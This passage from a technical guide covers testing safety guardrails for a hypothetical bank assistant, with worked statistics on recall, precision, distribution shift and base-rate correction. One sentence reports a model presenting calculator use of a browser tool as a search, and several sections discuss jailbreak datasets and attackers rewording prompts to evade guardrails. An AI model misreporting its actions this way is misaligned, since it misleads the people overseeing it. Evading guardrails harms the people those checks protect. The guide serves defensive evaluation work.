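2. A language model writes pairs, each with an application's instructions and a user prompt that is either on-topic or off-topic. GPT-4o produced more than two million, half of each kind. To get variety, the developers changed the subject, the length and the model's sampling settings, and inserted random words into the request.
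3. They train a classifier on some of the pairs and test it on others.

The team trained two classifiers. A cross-encoder processes the instructions and the user's prompt as one text, while a bi-encoder processes them separately and combines the results. The table gives their recall on held-out GPT-4o prompts and on four outside datasets of harmful or jailbreak prompts.

| Test data | Cross-encoder recall | Bi-encoder recall |
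| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out GPT-4o prompts | 99% | 95% |
| HarmBench | 83% | 99% |
| TrustLLM | 78% | 97% |
| Harmful prompts specific to Singapore | 74% | 86% |
| JailbreakBench | 68% | 82% |

A developer choosing by the synthetic test score would have picked the cross-encoder, but the bi-encoder caught more on every outside dataset. Testing on prompts from other language models would have given little warning of this, since both classifiers kept an AUC of 0.99 on prompts from Gemini, Claude and Llama models. This may be because language models write similar prompts when given similar instructions.

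The outside datasets aren't real traffic either. Chua and colleagues paired each outside prompt with the instructions of a randomly chosen synthetic application, and counted harmful prompts as off-topic. JailbreakBench also contains harmless prompts, and most of these would be off-topic for a random application too. If the guardrail flags one, it counts as a false positive even though the decision is arguably right. Recall is therefore easier to interpret here than precision or AUC. The other three datasets contain almost only harmful prompts, so they can't measure false positives.

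Chua and colleagues warn that real usage might differ significantly from their synthetic data and recommend labelling real queries as soon as the product is live. GovTech has used the off-topic guardrail internally since September 2024.

A few real examples can make synthetic prompts more realistic. *Fence* (2026) describes a loop in which a language model writes prompts modelled on seed examples, a second program tries to tell them from the originals, and an optimiser rewrites the model's instructions for the next round. (The second program's method can also measure how much any two datasets differ.) But if none of the bank's 50 seed messages is about a dead relative's account, the loop can produce very convincing prompts without producing any on that subject.

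### A test set generated from written policies

A tester can also start from rules instead of a product description. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a test set built this way, also known as GuardSet-X. A software agent collected more than 150 policy documents in eight fields, including finance, law and social media, and GPT-4o helped turn them into more than 1,000 rules in over 400 risk categories. Language models with few safety restrictions then wrote examples that break each rule, and a model wrote safe counterparts on the same topics with the intent reversed. The researchers also turned examples into statements, questions and conversations, and added attack text to some of them. The test set has more than 100,000 examples.

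The bank could do this with its own policy. For a rule against helping anyone get into another person's account, the harmful example might be a request for help getting past an ex-husband's security questions, and the safe one might be a question about how to tell whether an ex-husband has got past the customer's.

Such a set is useful for finding rules that a guardrail doesn't cover. Kang and colleagues tested 19 guardrails. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught 12.7% of the violations in social-media messaging and none in finance, while the 3B version of IBM's Granite Guardian caught 81.6% and 86.0%, respectively. Azure probably caught none in finance because its general-purpose filter was never meant to enforce financial rules, which a bank would want to know before buying it.

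Like other stress sets, this one can't predict error rates in use. The number of examples for each rule doesn't reflect how often users break it, and every safe example closely resembles a violation, whereas most of the bank's customers will ask about balances and opening hours.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A company that is only replacing the model behind an existing assistant already has real prompts. It lacks only the new model's answers, which it needs to test any guardrail that reads them. OpenAI's replay method for forecasting misbehaviour produces such answers. Williams and colleagues drew user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader counted misbehaviour in the replies, and after release they ran the same grader on real traffic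 to check the forecast. A developer could run a guardrail over replies generated this way.

GPT-5.2 could hardly distinguish the replayed conversations from real ones. OpenAI reports that the model classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For conventional benchmarks, the figure was at least 98.9%.

The forecasts were less impressive than the realism, with a median error of a factor of 1.5 and some much larger errors. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use the browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but they later observed a rate of 35.2 per 100,000. Across all 20 categories, the GPT-5.4 forecast was no more accurate than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's, although it was more accurate for most categories whose rates changed substantially.

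The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay and production systems. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for guardrail testers because it suggests that what users typed didn't change much between model versions. A product launch or a new tool could change it more.

Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files and websites that may have changed. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 staff coding sessions. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. That rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the code as it had stood at the time,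 a database of past tool responses and read-only network access.

### Shadow deployment

Shadow deployment requires live traffic, so the bank can't use it before the assistant opens. For the first few weeks after launch, the bank could enforce a stricter guardrail and log the candidate's decisions without acting on them. But the candidate will have no answers to classify for prompts that the stricter guardrail blocks.

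Anthropic measured its 0.05% refusal rate in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. Cunningham and colleagues also used the deployment to measure the share of traffic that the first stage passed to the second, about 5.5%, and calculated the running cost from that share. A tester can measure all of this without labels and break it down by language, customer group or week.

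The flag rate alone doesn't reveal the error rates. If $f$ is the flag rate, $b$ the base rate, $R$ recall and $F$ the false positive rate, then

$$f = bR + (1-b)F.$$

The shadow log gives $f$ but not the other three quantities. The false positive rate $F$ can't exceed $f/(1-b)$, which is close to $f$ when harmful queries are rare. But $f$ sets no useful limit on recall, so a guardrail that flags 0.05% of traffic might be catching nearly every harmful query or none.

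Labelling the flagged queries is enough to estimate precision and the false positive rate, but not recall. Suppose the candidate flags 500 of a million queries, and reviewers find that 90 are harmful and 410 harmless. Precision is 18% and the false positive rate is about 0.041%. Recall is 90% if the million queries contained 100 harmful ones, but only 9% if they contained 1,000. The flagged queries are the same in both cases, so the tester also has to label a sample of the unflagged ones, using the weights described earlier.

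Comparing two guardrails takes less work. If both run in shadow on the same traffic, any query that both flag or both pass affects their counts equally, so reviewers need to label only the disagreements. Suppose guardrail A alone flags 300 queries, of which 40 are harmful, and guardrail B alone flags 200, of which 90 are harmful. B then caught 50 more harmful queries than A that month and raised 150 fewer false alarms. The bank can learn this from 500 labels, though it still won't know the recall of either guardrail.

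A shadow deployment also can't show how people react to being blocked. Customers with harmless questions might reword them, or give up and phone the bank. Attackers have no reason to look for wording that evades the guardrail while their first attempts get answers, but they will start looking once it blocks them. Recall may then fall below the shadow estimate, even if the shadow traffic was carefully labelled.

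## Measuring how far an evaluation set differs from real traffic

Once the bank's assistant is live, the bank can compare a random sample of real messages with the evaluation set it built before launch. The sample doesn't need labels, so it can be large.

It makes sense to compare real traffic with only the harmless part of the evaluation set, because real traffic is almost all harmless. A set that is half harmful would look different however good its harmless half was. Comparing the harmful parts requires harmful messages from the log, which are scarce. *CG-Probes* (2026), a study of guardrails for patients' questions, found that only 28 of 10,128 labelled real queries had the top severity grade on one of its safety scales, and only 2 had it on another.

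### Simple comparisons

Suppose the bank compares the 5,000 harmless messages in its evaluation set with 5,000 real ones:

| | Evaluation set | Traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under five words | 20% | 45% |
| In Polish | 4% | 18% |
| About a lost or stolen card | 12% | 7% |
| Second or later message in a conversation | 0% | 55% |
| Includes tool output, such as a retrieved help page | 0% | 12% |

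At these sample sizes, the sampling error in each figure is at most about 1.4 points either way, so all five differences are real. The bank should use the same program to assign topics and languages in both columns, because two different programs would label some of the same messages differently.

The difference in the last row is easy to overlook, but it can change a guardrail's decisions. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) added retrieved documents to queries and counted how often guardrails changed their verdict. Harmless Wikipedia pages tended to shift input guardrails' verdicts towards "safe", which removed some false positives but also made the guardrails miss unsafe requests. A test without tool output could therefore overstate both the false positive rate and recall.

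Two sets can match on every property and still differ in how the properties combine. For example, 18% of the evaluation set might be in Polish and 55% might be follow-up messages, with no Polish follow-ups. Checking every combination by hand soon becomes impractical.

### Traffic with no close test example

A coverage check looks for groups of real messages that resemble nothing in the evaluation set. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. The bank then needs a definition of "close", which it can take from the traffic itself:

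1. Compute embeddings for 4,000 real messages and 2,000 harmless evaluation messages, and split the real ones into two halves.
2. For each message in the first half, find the distance to its nearest neighbour in the second half. Set the cutoff so that 95% of these distances fall below it.
3. For each message in the first half, find the distance to the nearest evaluation message, and count how many exceed the cutoff.
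4. Group the messages beyond the cutoff into clusters and read some from each.

If the evaluation set matched traffic, about 100 of the 2,000 messages would exceed the cutoff. Suppose 340 do, and 60 of them ask about a dead relative's account. That topic makes up 3% of traffic, and the evaluation set doesn't test how the guardrail handles it. The guardrail might flag none of these messages or all of them, so this topic alone could raise the false positive rate on real traffic by up to 3 points.

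*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related rule to compare recordings from self-driving cars. It pools two datasets, finds the nearest neighbours of each recording, and sets aside any neighbourhood where either dataset supplies less than a minimum share (at most 5%) of the neighbours. The bank could use the same rule if it pools equal numbers from each source.

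The measured difference between two datasets depends on the embedding. When Lu and colleagues shortened their embeddings from 64 numbers to 10, the regions where the datasets differed hardly overlapped with the earlier ones. With 128 numbers, they found no such regions. A cluster is more trustworthy if it appears with two different embedding models rather than only one. Embeddings can also place "How do thieves get people's PINs?" near "How do I get her PIN?", although a guardrail should treat them differently.

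### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on guardrail scores

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the scores that a guardrail gives to the two sets. Let $F_E(s)$ be the share of evaluation messages that score $s$ or lower, and $F_T(s)$ the same share for traffic. The test statistic is the largest gap between them at any score:

$$D = \max_s |F_E(s) - F_T(s)|.$$

The tester runs the guardrail on the evaluation set and a sample of real traffic. For every score, the tester calculates the share of each set's messages that score at or below it, then takes the largest gap between the two shares, $D$. If the sets came from the same source, $D$ would exceed about $1.36\sqrt{(n+m)/(nm)}$ only 5% of the time, where $n$ and $m$ are the two sample sizes. With 1,000 messages in each set, that limit is 0.061.

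Suppose 70% of evaluation messages and 84% of traffic score below 0.05, and the gap is no larger at any other score. Then $D$ is 0.14, and the test rejects the hypothesis that the two sets have the same score distribution. But if the guardrail flags only messages that score 0.5 or higher, the gap at 0.05 doesn't affect users. The gap at 0.5 is the difference in the share of messages flagged, and it may be much smaller than $D$.

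The test takes little compute and works well for such a simple method. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of detecting simulated changes in image data. The best method overall ran KS tests on the outputs of the classifier already in use, with a correction for running several tests at once.

The KS test's main weakness is that very different messages can get the same scores. If a new kind of attack scores as low as a question about opening hours, the scores don't reveal it. The test also reacts to changes in the mix of messages that have nothing to do with accuracy. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) built a continuous monitor from the KS test, and it detected 86.8% of the simulated changes. However, most of the changes replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, which should alter the scores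 even if the classifier works perfectly. On varied production traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent unless Leong recalibrated the monitor on representative traffic.

### Maximum mean discrepancy on embeddings

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the texts through their embeddings, so it can find differences that the guardrail's scores miss. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it with a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two items. A common choice is $k(a,b) = \exp(-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. Testers often set $\sigma$ to the median distance between items. For evaluation messages $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and traffic messages $y_1,\dots,y_m$, the estimate is

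$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j).$$

The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the average similarity within the evaluation set, plus the average similarity within traffic, minus twice the average similarity between the two. If the averages are 0.30, 0.24 and 0.25, the squared MMD is 0.30 + 0.24 − 0.50 = 0.04. To test whether chance could produce that value, the tester pools the messages, shuffles which set each belongs to and recalculates the statistic, repeating the shuffle and recalculation perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that give at least 0.04.

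The amount of computation grows with the square of the sample size. Two sets of 1,000 messages have about 2 million pairs, and two sets of 100,000 have about 20 billion. Gretton and colleagues also offer a faster version, but it needs more data to be equally sensitive.

A squared MMD of 0.04 is also hard to interpret. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that pairs of datasets with the same MMD can be easier or harder to tell apart, depending on how concentrated each dataset is. The paper divides the squared MMD by four minus the two within-set averages (for a kernel whose maximum is 1). In the example above, this gives 0.04/3.46, or 0.012. If both sets were tighter, with within-set averages of 0.80 and 0.74 and a between-set average of 0.75, the squared MMD would still be 0.04, but the adjusted figure would be 0.016. The adjustment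 makes comparisons between pairs of datasets fairer, but neither figure can be converted into a guardrail's error rates.

To see where the sets differ, the tester can subtract each message's average similarity to traffic from its average similarity to the evaluation set. Messages with strongly negative values are typical of traffic and uncommon in the evaluation set.

### The classifier two-sample test

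For most testers, the easiest test to interpret is one in which a model learns to tell the two sets apart. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure. With 1,000 harmless evaluation messages and 1,000 real ones, it works like this:

1. Label the evaluation messages 0 and the real messages 1. These labels record the source and have nothing to do with harm.
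2. Shuffle the messages and put half aside, so that 500 from each source are available for training and 500 from each remain unseen.
3. Train a classifier on the first half to predict the source. A simple model on top of embeddings is enough to start with.
4. Measure its accuracy on the 1,000 unseen messages:

$$\hat{a} = \frac{\text{number of unseen messages assigned to the right source}}{n_{\text{test}}}.$$

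5. Compare $\hat{a}$ with 50%, the expected accuracy if the sets match.

If the sets match, the accuracy is approximately normal with mean $\tfrac12$ and variance $1/(4n_{\text{test}})$. For 1,000 unseen messages, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, so 95% of results would fall between 46.9% and 53.1%.

Suppose the bank's classifier gets 620 of the 1,000 right. Its accuracy is 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of

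$$0.62 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{1{,}000}} = 59\%\text{ to }65\%.$$

The sets clearly differ. The classifier might label 64% of real messages as traffic, but also 40% of evaluation messages. The difference between those shares, 24 points, is twice the amount by which accuracy exceeds 50%. Lu and colleagues prove that for the best possible classifier, this figure equals the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two sources in the share of items with any given property. Being flagged by the guardrail is one such property, so the flag rates on the two sources can't differ by more than the total variation distance. The bank can't use 24 points as that limit, though, because a better classifier might separate the sets further.

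The bank should then read the unseen messages that the classifier labeled most confidently. Suppose that of the 50 it most confidently assigned to traffic, 19 are in Polish, 14 are fragments such as "card declined again", and 9 make sense only as replies ("no, the other one"). Of the 50 it most confidently assigned to the evaluation set, almost all are complete sentences, and 22 begin with "Can you explain". If the bank adds Polish messages to the evaluation set and the classifier's accuracy on fresh messages falls to 58%, language accounted for part of the difference between the two sets.

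Reading the messages will also help the bank find trivial differences between the two sets. If the log export adds a line break to every message, or the privacy filter replaces names with "NAME_1", the classifier can approach 100% accuracy from these marks alone. The bank should remove them from both sets and run the test again.

Testing on unseen messages is essential because a linear model can almost always separate the training messages perfectly when the embedding has more dimensions than there are training messages, even if both sets come from the same source. The unseen messages should also be independent of the training messages and of each other. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the standard correction for prompts that come in families, such as rewrites of one template. For $n$ prompts in families of $m$, with a correlation of $\rho$ within families,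 the effective sample size is $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$. With families of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 messages carry about as much information as 526 independent ones. Keeping each family entirely in either the training set or the test set stops the classifier from recognising near-copies.

The test uses half the data for training, so it is a poor choice for small sets. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), a review of such tests, explains that more training data makes a better classifier but leaves fewer items to measure it on. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes that counting only right and wrong answers makes the test less sensitive. A message classified with 51% confidence counts as much as one classified with 99%.

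### Sample size and choice of classifier

Rabanser and colleagues measured how often each kind of test detected simulated changes in two image collections. The changes included noise, rotation and the removal of one class of image.

| New images available | KS on a classifier's outputs | MMD on compressed images | Classifier two-sample test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 19% | 20% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 43% | 21% |
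| 1,000 | 70% | 61% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | Not run | 67% |

The figures may differ for text, but a classifier test on 100 messages is unlikely to be informative there either. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) reports a partial reproduction with average deviations of 3 to 5 points. In that reproduction, the removal of a class was hard to detect. With 1,000 images, MMD detected it 60% of the time in one collection and 27% in the other, and the KS tests did worse.

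Lu and colleagues studied the classifier test in more detail, using about 177,000 short recordings of other vehicles cutting in front of self-driving cars. They compared recordings from different regions and from different weeks in one region, always with the same version of the driving software, and varied the classifier and its training data. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across settings and repeated runs.

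| What the researchers varied | Different regions | Different weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of classifier (6 types) | 65.8% ± 2.9 | 54.9% ± 0.8 |
| Balance of the two sources in training | 70.9% ± 3.7 | 57.7% ± 8.4 |
| Number of training items | 64.1% ± 3.3 | 52.6% ± 2.1 |
| Size and regularisation of the classifier | 67.1% ± 2.7 | 54.9% ± 0.3 |

Regions were easier to tell apart than weeks under every setting, so that ranking is dependable. The individual numbers are less dependable, because a classifier with too little training data can miss most of a small difference, like that between weeks. The bank's 62% came from only 500 training messages per source, so a larger sample might well raise it.

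An accuracy figure needs a baseline. The bank can run the same procedure, with the same classifier and sample sizes, on two random halves of one week's traffic and then on traffic from two different weeks. If accuracy is 50% for the halves and 54% for the two weeks, then 62% for the evaluation set means that it differs from traffic more than one week differs from another. Zhou and colleagues similarly use a known pair of datasets to set the distance they will tolerate.

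### Why the p-value is a poor decision rule

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if both sets came from the same source. An evaluation set and live traffic almost never come from exactly the same source, so a small p-value mostly shows that the sample was large enough to detect the difference.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for the chance that the classifier test gets a significant result. If the classifier's true accuracy is $\tfrac12+\epsilon$, and $z$ is 1.645 for a test at the 5% level, the chance is

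$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n_{\text{test}}} - z/2}{\sqrt{1/4-\epsilon^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. It gives the following results:

| True accuracy | Unseen messages | Chance of p < 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 40 | 35% |
| 60% | 100 | 64% |
| 55% | 1,000 | 94% |
| 50.5% | 100,000 | 94% |

A tester with 40 unseen messages would usually miss a large difference between the evaluation set and real traffic, while one with 100,000 would nearly always reject a set almost indistinguishable from that traffic.

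Even a random split can fail a statistical test for differences between the training and test sets. Researchers usually treat the official training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as samples from the same source. Rabanser and colleagues found that the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set, with a p-value of $2.7 \times 10^{-10}$. The difference had no worrying effect on the digit classifier's accuracy.

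The number of shuffles also limits how small a p-value can be. With 80 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 1/81, or about 0.012. In an experiment with artificial data, Lu and colleagues got that p-value for both a small local change and a complete change in the data, although the classifier's accuracy was 53.1% in the first case and 64.9% in the second.

Zhou and colleagues test whether the distance between the two sets is greater than a tolerance $\epsilon$, rather than whether the sets are identical. This is closer to what a tester wants to know, but it needs different calculations, because shuffling assumes that messages from the two sets are interchangeable, which is no longer true if the sets may differ a little. If the test doesn't reject, the sets may be close enough, or the sample may have been too small. To argue that they are close enough, a tester needs a confidence interval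 for the distance that lies entirely below the tolerance.

### Judging a difference by its effect on error rates

Even a well-chosen tolerance on distance may have little to do with a guardrail's errors. When Lu and colleagues compared weeks of road recordings, the classifier test had an accuracy of 53.4%, and the share of uncomfortable driving events differed by 0.16 percentage points (6.24% against 6.08%). In their artificial data, the test had a similar accuracy of 53.1%, but the outcome they measured differed by 6.3 points, roughly 40 times as much.

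The bank should therefore decide in advance how much error it can accept, say 0.3 points on the false positive rate and 5 points on recall, and judge each difference against those margins. For a property such as language, the approximate effect on the false positive rate is

$$(\text{share in traffic} - \text{share in evaluation set}) \times (\text{rate with the property} - \text{rate without it}).$$

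Suppose the guardrail wrongly flags 50 of the 5,000 harmless evaluation messages, or 1%. It flags 10 of the 200 Polish messages (5%) and 40 of the other 4,800 (0.83%), a difference of 4.17 points. The share of Polish messages is 14 points higher in traffic than in the evaluation set, so the expected effect on the false positive rate is 0.14 × 4.17, or about 0.58 points. The share of short messages differs more, by 25 points, but the guardrail flags 1.1% of them and 0.975% of longer ones, so the effect is about 0.03 points. The bank should add Polish messages to the evaluation set and can ignore the difference in length.

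The 5% figure is based on only 10 flagged messages, and its 95% interval is about 2.7% to 9%. The formula also assumes that Polish messages in the evaluation set resemble real ones, which may not be true if a translator wrote them.

The flag rate on traffic can be measured without labels, so it offers a check on the total effect. Suppose the guardrail flags 3,200 of 200,000 real messages. If at most 400 of the 200,000 are harmful, at least 2,800 of the flags are false positives, and the false positive rate on traffic is between 1.4% and 1.6%. The evaluation set gave 1%, with an interval of roughly 0.8% to 1.3%. So the evaluation set understates the rate, and language could account for most of the difference.

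That check applies to only one guardrail. Another guardrail that handles Polish and English equally well would have the same false positive rate on both sets, so the evaluation set would be representative for it in this respect. The bank should repeat the calculation when it replaces its guardrail.

Labels can also show whether a difference matters when nobody can identify the property behind it. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the items that the classifier test most confidently assigns to the new data, and measuring errors on those. In their experiments, this distinguished harmful changes from harmless ones with labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the items. For a collection of photographed objects, for example, the tests easily distinguished pictures taken from opposite sides, but the image classifier was just as accurate on both. The bank could label the 200 messages that the test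 most confidently assigns to real traffic. If the guardrail wrongly flags 20 of them, there is a problem, although its overall rate of wrong flags will probably be below 10% because these messages are extreme cases.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents an alarm that needs no labels for the new data. It is designed for models that classify rows of tabular data. The alarm briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its own predictions on new data while staying correct on known examples, which tends to be easier when the model would make errors on the new data. It matched or beat 15 alternatives at detecting harmful changes and gave fewer false alarms on harmless ones. But the theorem behind it covers only extreme changes, and the theorem's condition failed on all ten benchmarks where it was estimated. The alarm would need testing on a text guardrail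 before anyone relied on it there.

The bank can't estimate recall from the flag rate, so it has to compare the harmful half of its evaluation set with real harmful messages found by score-based sampling. A few dozen of these messages are enough to describe the differences, but not to measure their effect on recall to within 5 percentage points.

### Rare attacks, wrong labels and stress sets

Suppose the evaluation set matches traffic except that 0.2% of real messages use a new jailbreak template. The total variation distance is then at most 0.2%, so even the best possible classifier would tell the two sets apart with only 50.1% accuracy. The bank would need about 1.5 million unseen messages for an 80% chance of a significant result. Yet the guardrail's recall on real traffic would be zero if the jailbreak messages were the only harmful ones and it missed them all.

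The bank might find the template by reading the messages that the classifier assigns most confidently, if the training half contained enough examples. But it would expect only two examples in a sample of 1,000 real messages. MMD and the KS test have the same problem because they compare whole distributions, and such a small fraction of messages barely changes their results.

None of the three tests uses the harm labels. If someone swapped "harmful" and "harmless" throughout the evaluation set, comparing all its messages with traffic would give the same result. The tests also can't detect concept shift, such as a change of policy, so a reviewer has to check the labels separately.

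A stress set is expected to differ greatly from ordinary traffic. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 or 0.19 to one another, depending on the method, but only about 0.06 to the real queries.

Kaur points out that the comparison can't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks. A benchmark that is far from ordinary use may be close to what attackers send, or far from that too. Finding out would take a large collection of real attack traffic, and Kaur knows of no public one. A company that logs its blocked queries can start by comparing its stress set with the attacks in that log, but these will mostly be attacks that some filter caught.

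## Correcting test results for a different mix of queries

A tester who knows how an evaluation set differs from traffic can sometimes correct the measured error rates instead of building a new set. If the only difference is that harmful queries are rarer in traffic, a short formula is enough. If traffic has different kinds of harmless queries, the tester can weight some test examples more heavily than others. Neither method helps if the policy has changed, because the labels are then out of date.

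### Precision at a lower base rate

Let $r$ be recall, $f$ the false positive rate and $\pi$ the base rate. (In the shadow-deployment formula, $f$ stood for the flag rate, which is $q$ from here on.) Out of $N$ queries, $\pi N$ are harmful, and the guardrail flags $r\pi N$ of them. The other $(1-\pi)N$ are harmless, and it flags $f(1-\pi)N$ of those. Precision is the harmful share of everything flagged, and $N$ cancels:

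$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

Take the guardrail with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate from the balanced test. On 100,000 queries it would produce these flags:

| Base rate | Harmful queries flagged | Harmless queries flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

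*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) also uses the last three rows as a worked example, with a defence against faked video calls as the guardrail. AUC would be the same in every row, so reporting only AUC would hide the problem.

When harmful queries are rare, the false positive rate affects precision much more than recall does. At a base rate of 0.1%, raising recall from 90% to 100% would lift precision from 8.3% to only 9.1%, while cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would lift it to 47.4%. An operator can also raise the base rate by running the guardrail in fewer places. Ho and colleagues suggest checking only high-value decisions, which for a bank might mean requests to move money.

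The formula predicts precision accurately only if the false positive rate used in it matches the rate on real traffic. If the guardrail flags 30% of deliberately difficult harmless prompts but 1% of ordinary ones, a tester who uses the 30% will predict a precision of 2.9% at a 1% base rate, when the real figure is 47.6%. The base rate is usually uncertain too, so Ho and colleagues recommend reporting precision over a plausible range. If the bank believes that between 0.1% and 0.5% of its messages are harmful, it should expect a precision between 8% and 31%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that monitor other models, also reports precision at a stated base rate instead of the base rate of its own test data.

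### Estimating the base rate from the flag rate

A tester who knows recall and the false positive rate can solve the shadow-deployment formula, now written $q = r\pi + f(1-\pi)$, for the base rate:

$$\pi = \frac{q-f}{r-f}.$$

Suppose the same guardrail flags 1.89% of traffic. The estimated base rate is (1.89 − 1)/(90 − 1), or 1.0%. But if the true false positive rate on traffic is 0.5%, the same flag rate implies a base rate of 1.55%. With a false positive rate of 2%, the formula gives a negative base rate, so the tester can at least tell that something is wrong.

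Epidemiologists have used this correction since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade answers. Their confidence interval includes the uncertainty in the grader's own error rates. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the variance is

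$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\pi) \approx \frac{1}{(r-f)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-\pi)^2\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + \pi^2\frac{r(1-r)}{m_1}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of traffic messages, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of harmless and harmful test examples. With 200,000 messages and 5,000 test examples of each kind, the estimate is 1.0% with a margin of about 0.31 points. The uncertainty in $f$ accounts for 95% of the variance, so for this purpose a balanced test wastes labels on harmful examples. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing up the labels would give about 16 harmless examples for every harmful one, which reduces the margin to about 0.24 points.

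The interval covers only chance. It wouldn't include the 1.55% from the example above, where the test's harmless examples were harder than real ones.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest handles this. A language model labels a daily sample of content to estimate what share of views goes to material that breaks the rules. If that share is 0.1% and the model's false positive rate is also 0.1%, about half of what it labels as violations are mistakes. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction when the false positive rate reaches roughly a tenth of the measured rate. For the guardrail above, the false positive rate is more than half the measured rate, so the correction is essential. They also estimate the model's error rates from human checks on a random part of the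 same sample, so they don't have to assume that error rates from an older test still hold.

The correction becomes unstable when recall is low. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) attributes this to the denominator, $r-f$. With a recall of 30% and a false positive rate of 10%, an error of one point in the flag rate moves the estimated base rate by five points. *Catching One in Five* (2026) gives an extreme case from AI agents that handle transactions for customers. An automatic judge with a recall of about 20% flagged nothing in one dataset, which was weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong. That recall was a share of failure patterns and the flag rate was a share of conversation turns, so a tester would need to measure both in the same unit before using them in the formula.

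### The label-shift assumption

Both formulas require $r$ and $f$ to be the same in traffic as in the test, which is true under label shift. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) point out in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that nobody can estimate the new base rate from unlabelled data without some assumption about what stays fixed.

Lipton and colleagues extend the method to any number of categories. Suppose a guardrail labels queries as harmless, fraud or malware. The tester uses the test set to measure how often the guardrail gives each label to queries from each true category. The fractions of traffic that receive each label then give three equations for the three categories' unknown shares of traffic. Every category in traffic has to appear in the test set, and the guardrail has to tell the categories apart. If it treats fraud and malware identically, the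 equations have no unique solution.

Some other corrections fail even when label shift holds. One popular method subtracts the flag rate in the test from the true base rate in the test, then adds the difference to the flag rate in traffic. In the balanced test, the true base rate was 50% and the flag rate was 45.5%, a difference of 4.5 points. Adding that to the 1.89% flag rate in traffic gives an estimate of 6.4%, although the true base rate is 1.0%. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, this method was biased whenever the base rate differed between the two datasets, while the Rogan–Gladen estimator was not.

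The bank's data violate the label shift assumption. Its guardrail flagged 3,200 of 200,000 real messages, or 1.6%. With a recall of 90% and the test's false positive rate of 1%, the formula gives a base rate of 0.67%, or about 1,350 harmful messages. But the bank had reason to think there were at most 400. Most of the extra flags were false positives, many probably on Polish messages, but the formula counted them as harmful messages.

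At such low base rates, it is safer to label some of the flagged messages. Precision times the flag rate equals $r\pi$, so

$$\pi = \frac{q \times \text{precision}}{r}.$$

If reviewers label 500 of the 3,200 flagged messages and find 50 harmful, precision is 10%, and the estimated base rate is 0.16%/0.9, or 0.18%. This estimate doesn't use the test's false positive rate, but it does depend on recall. If the guardrail catches only 45% of real attacks rather than 90%, the base rate is twice as high.

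### Weighting examples to match traffic

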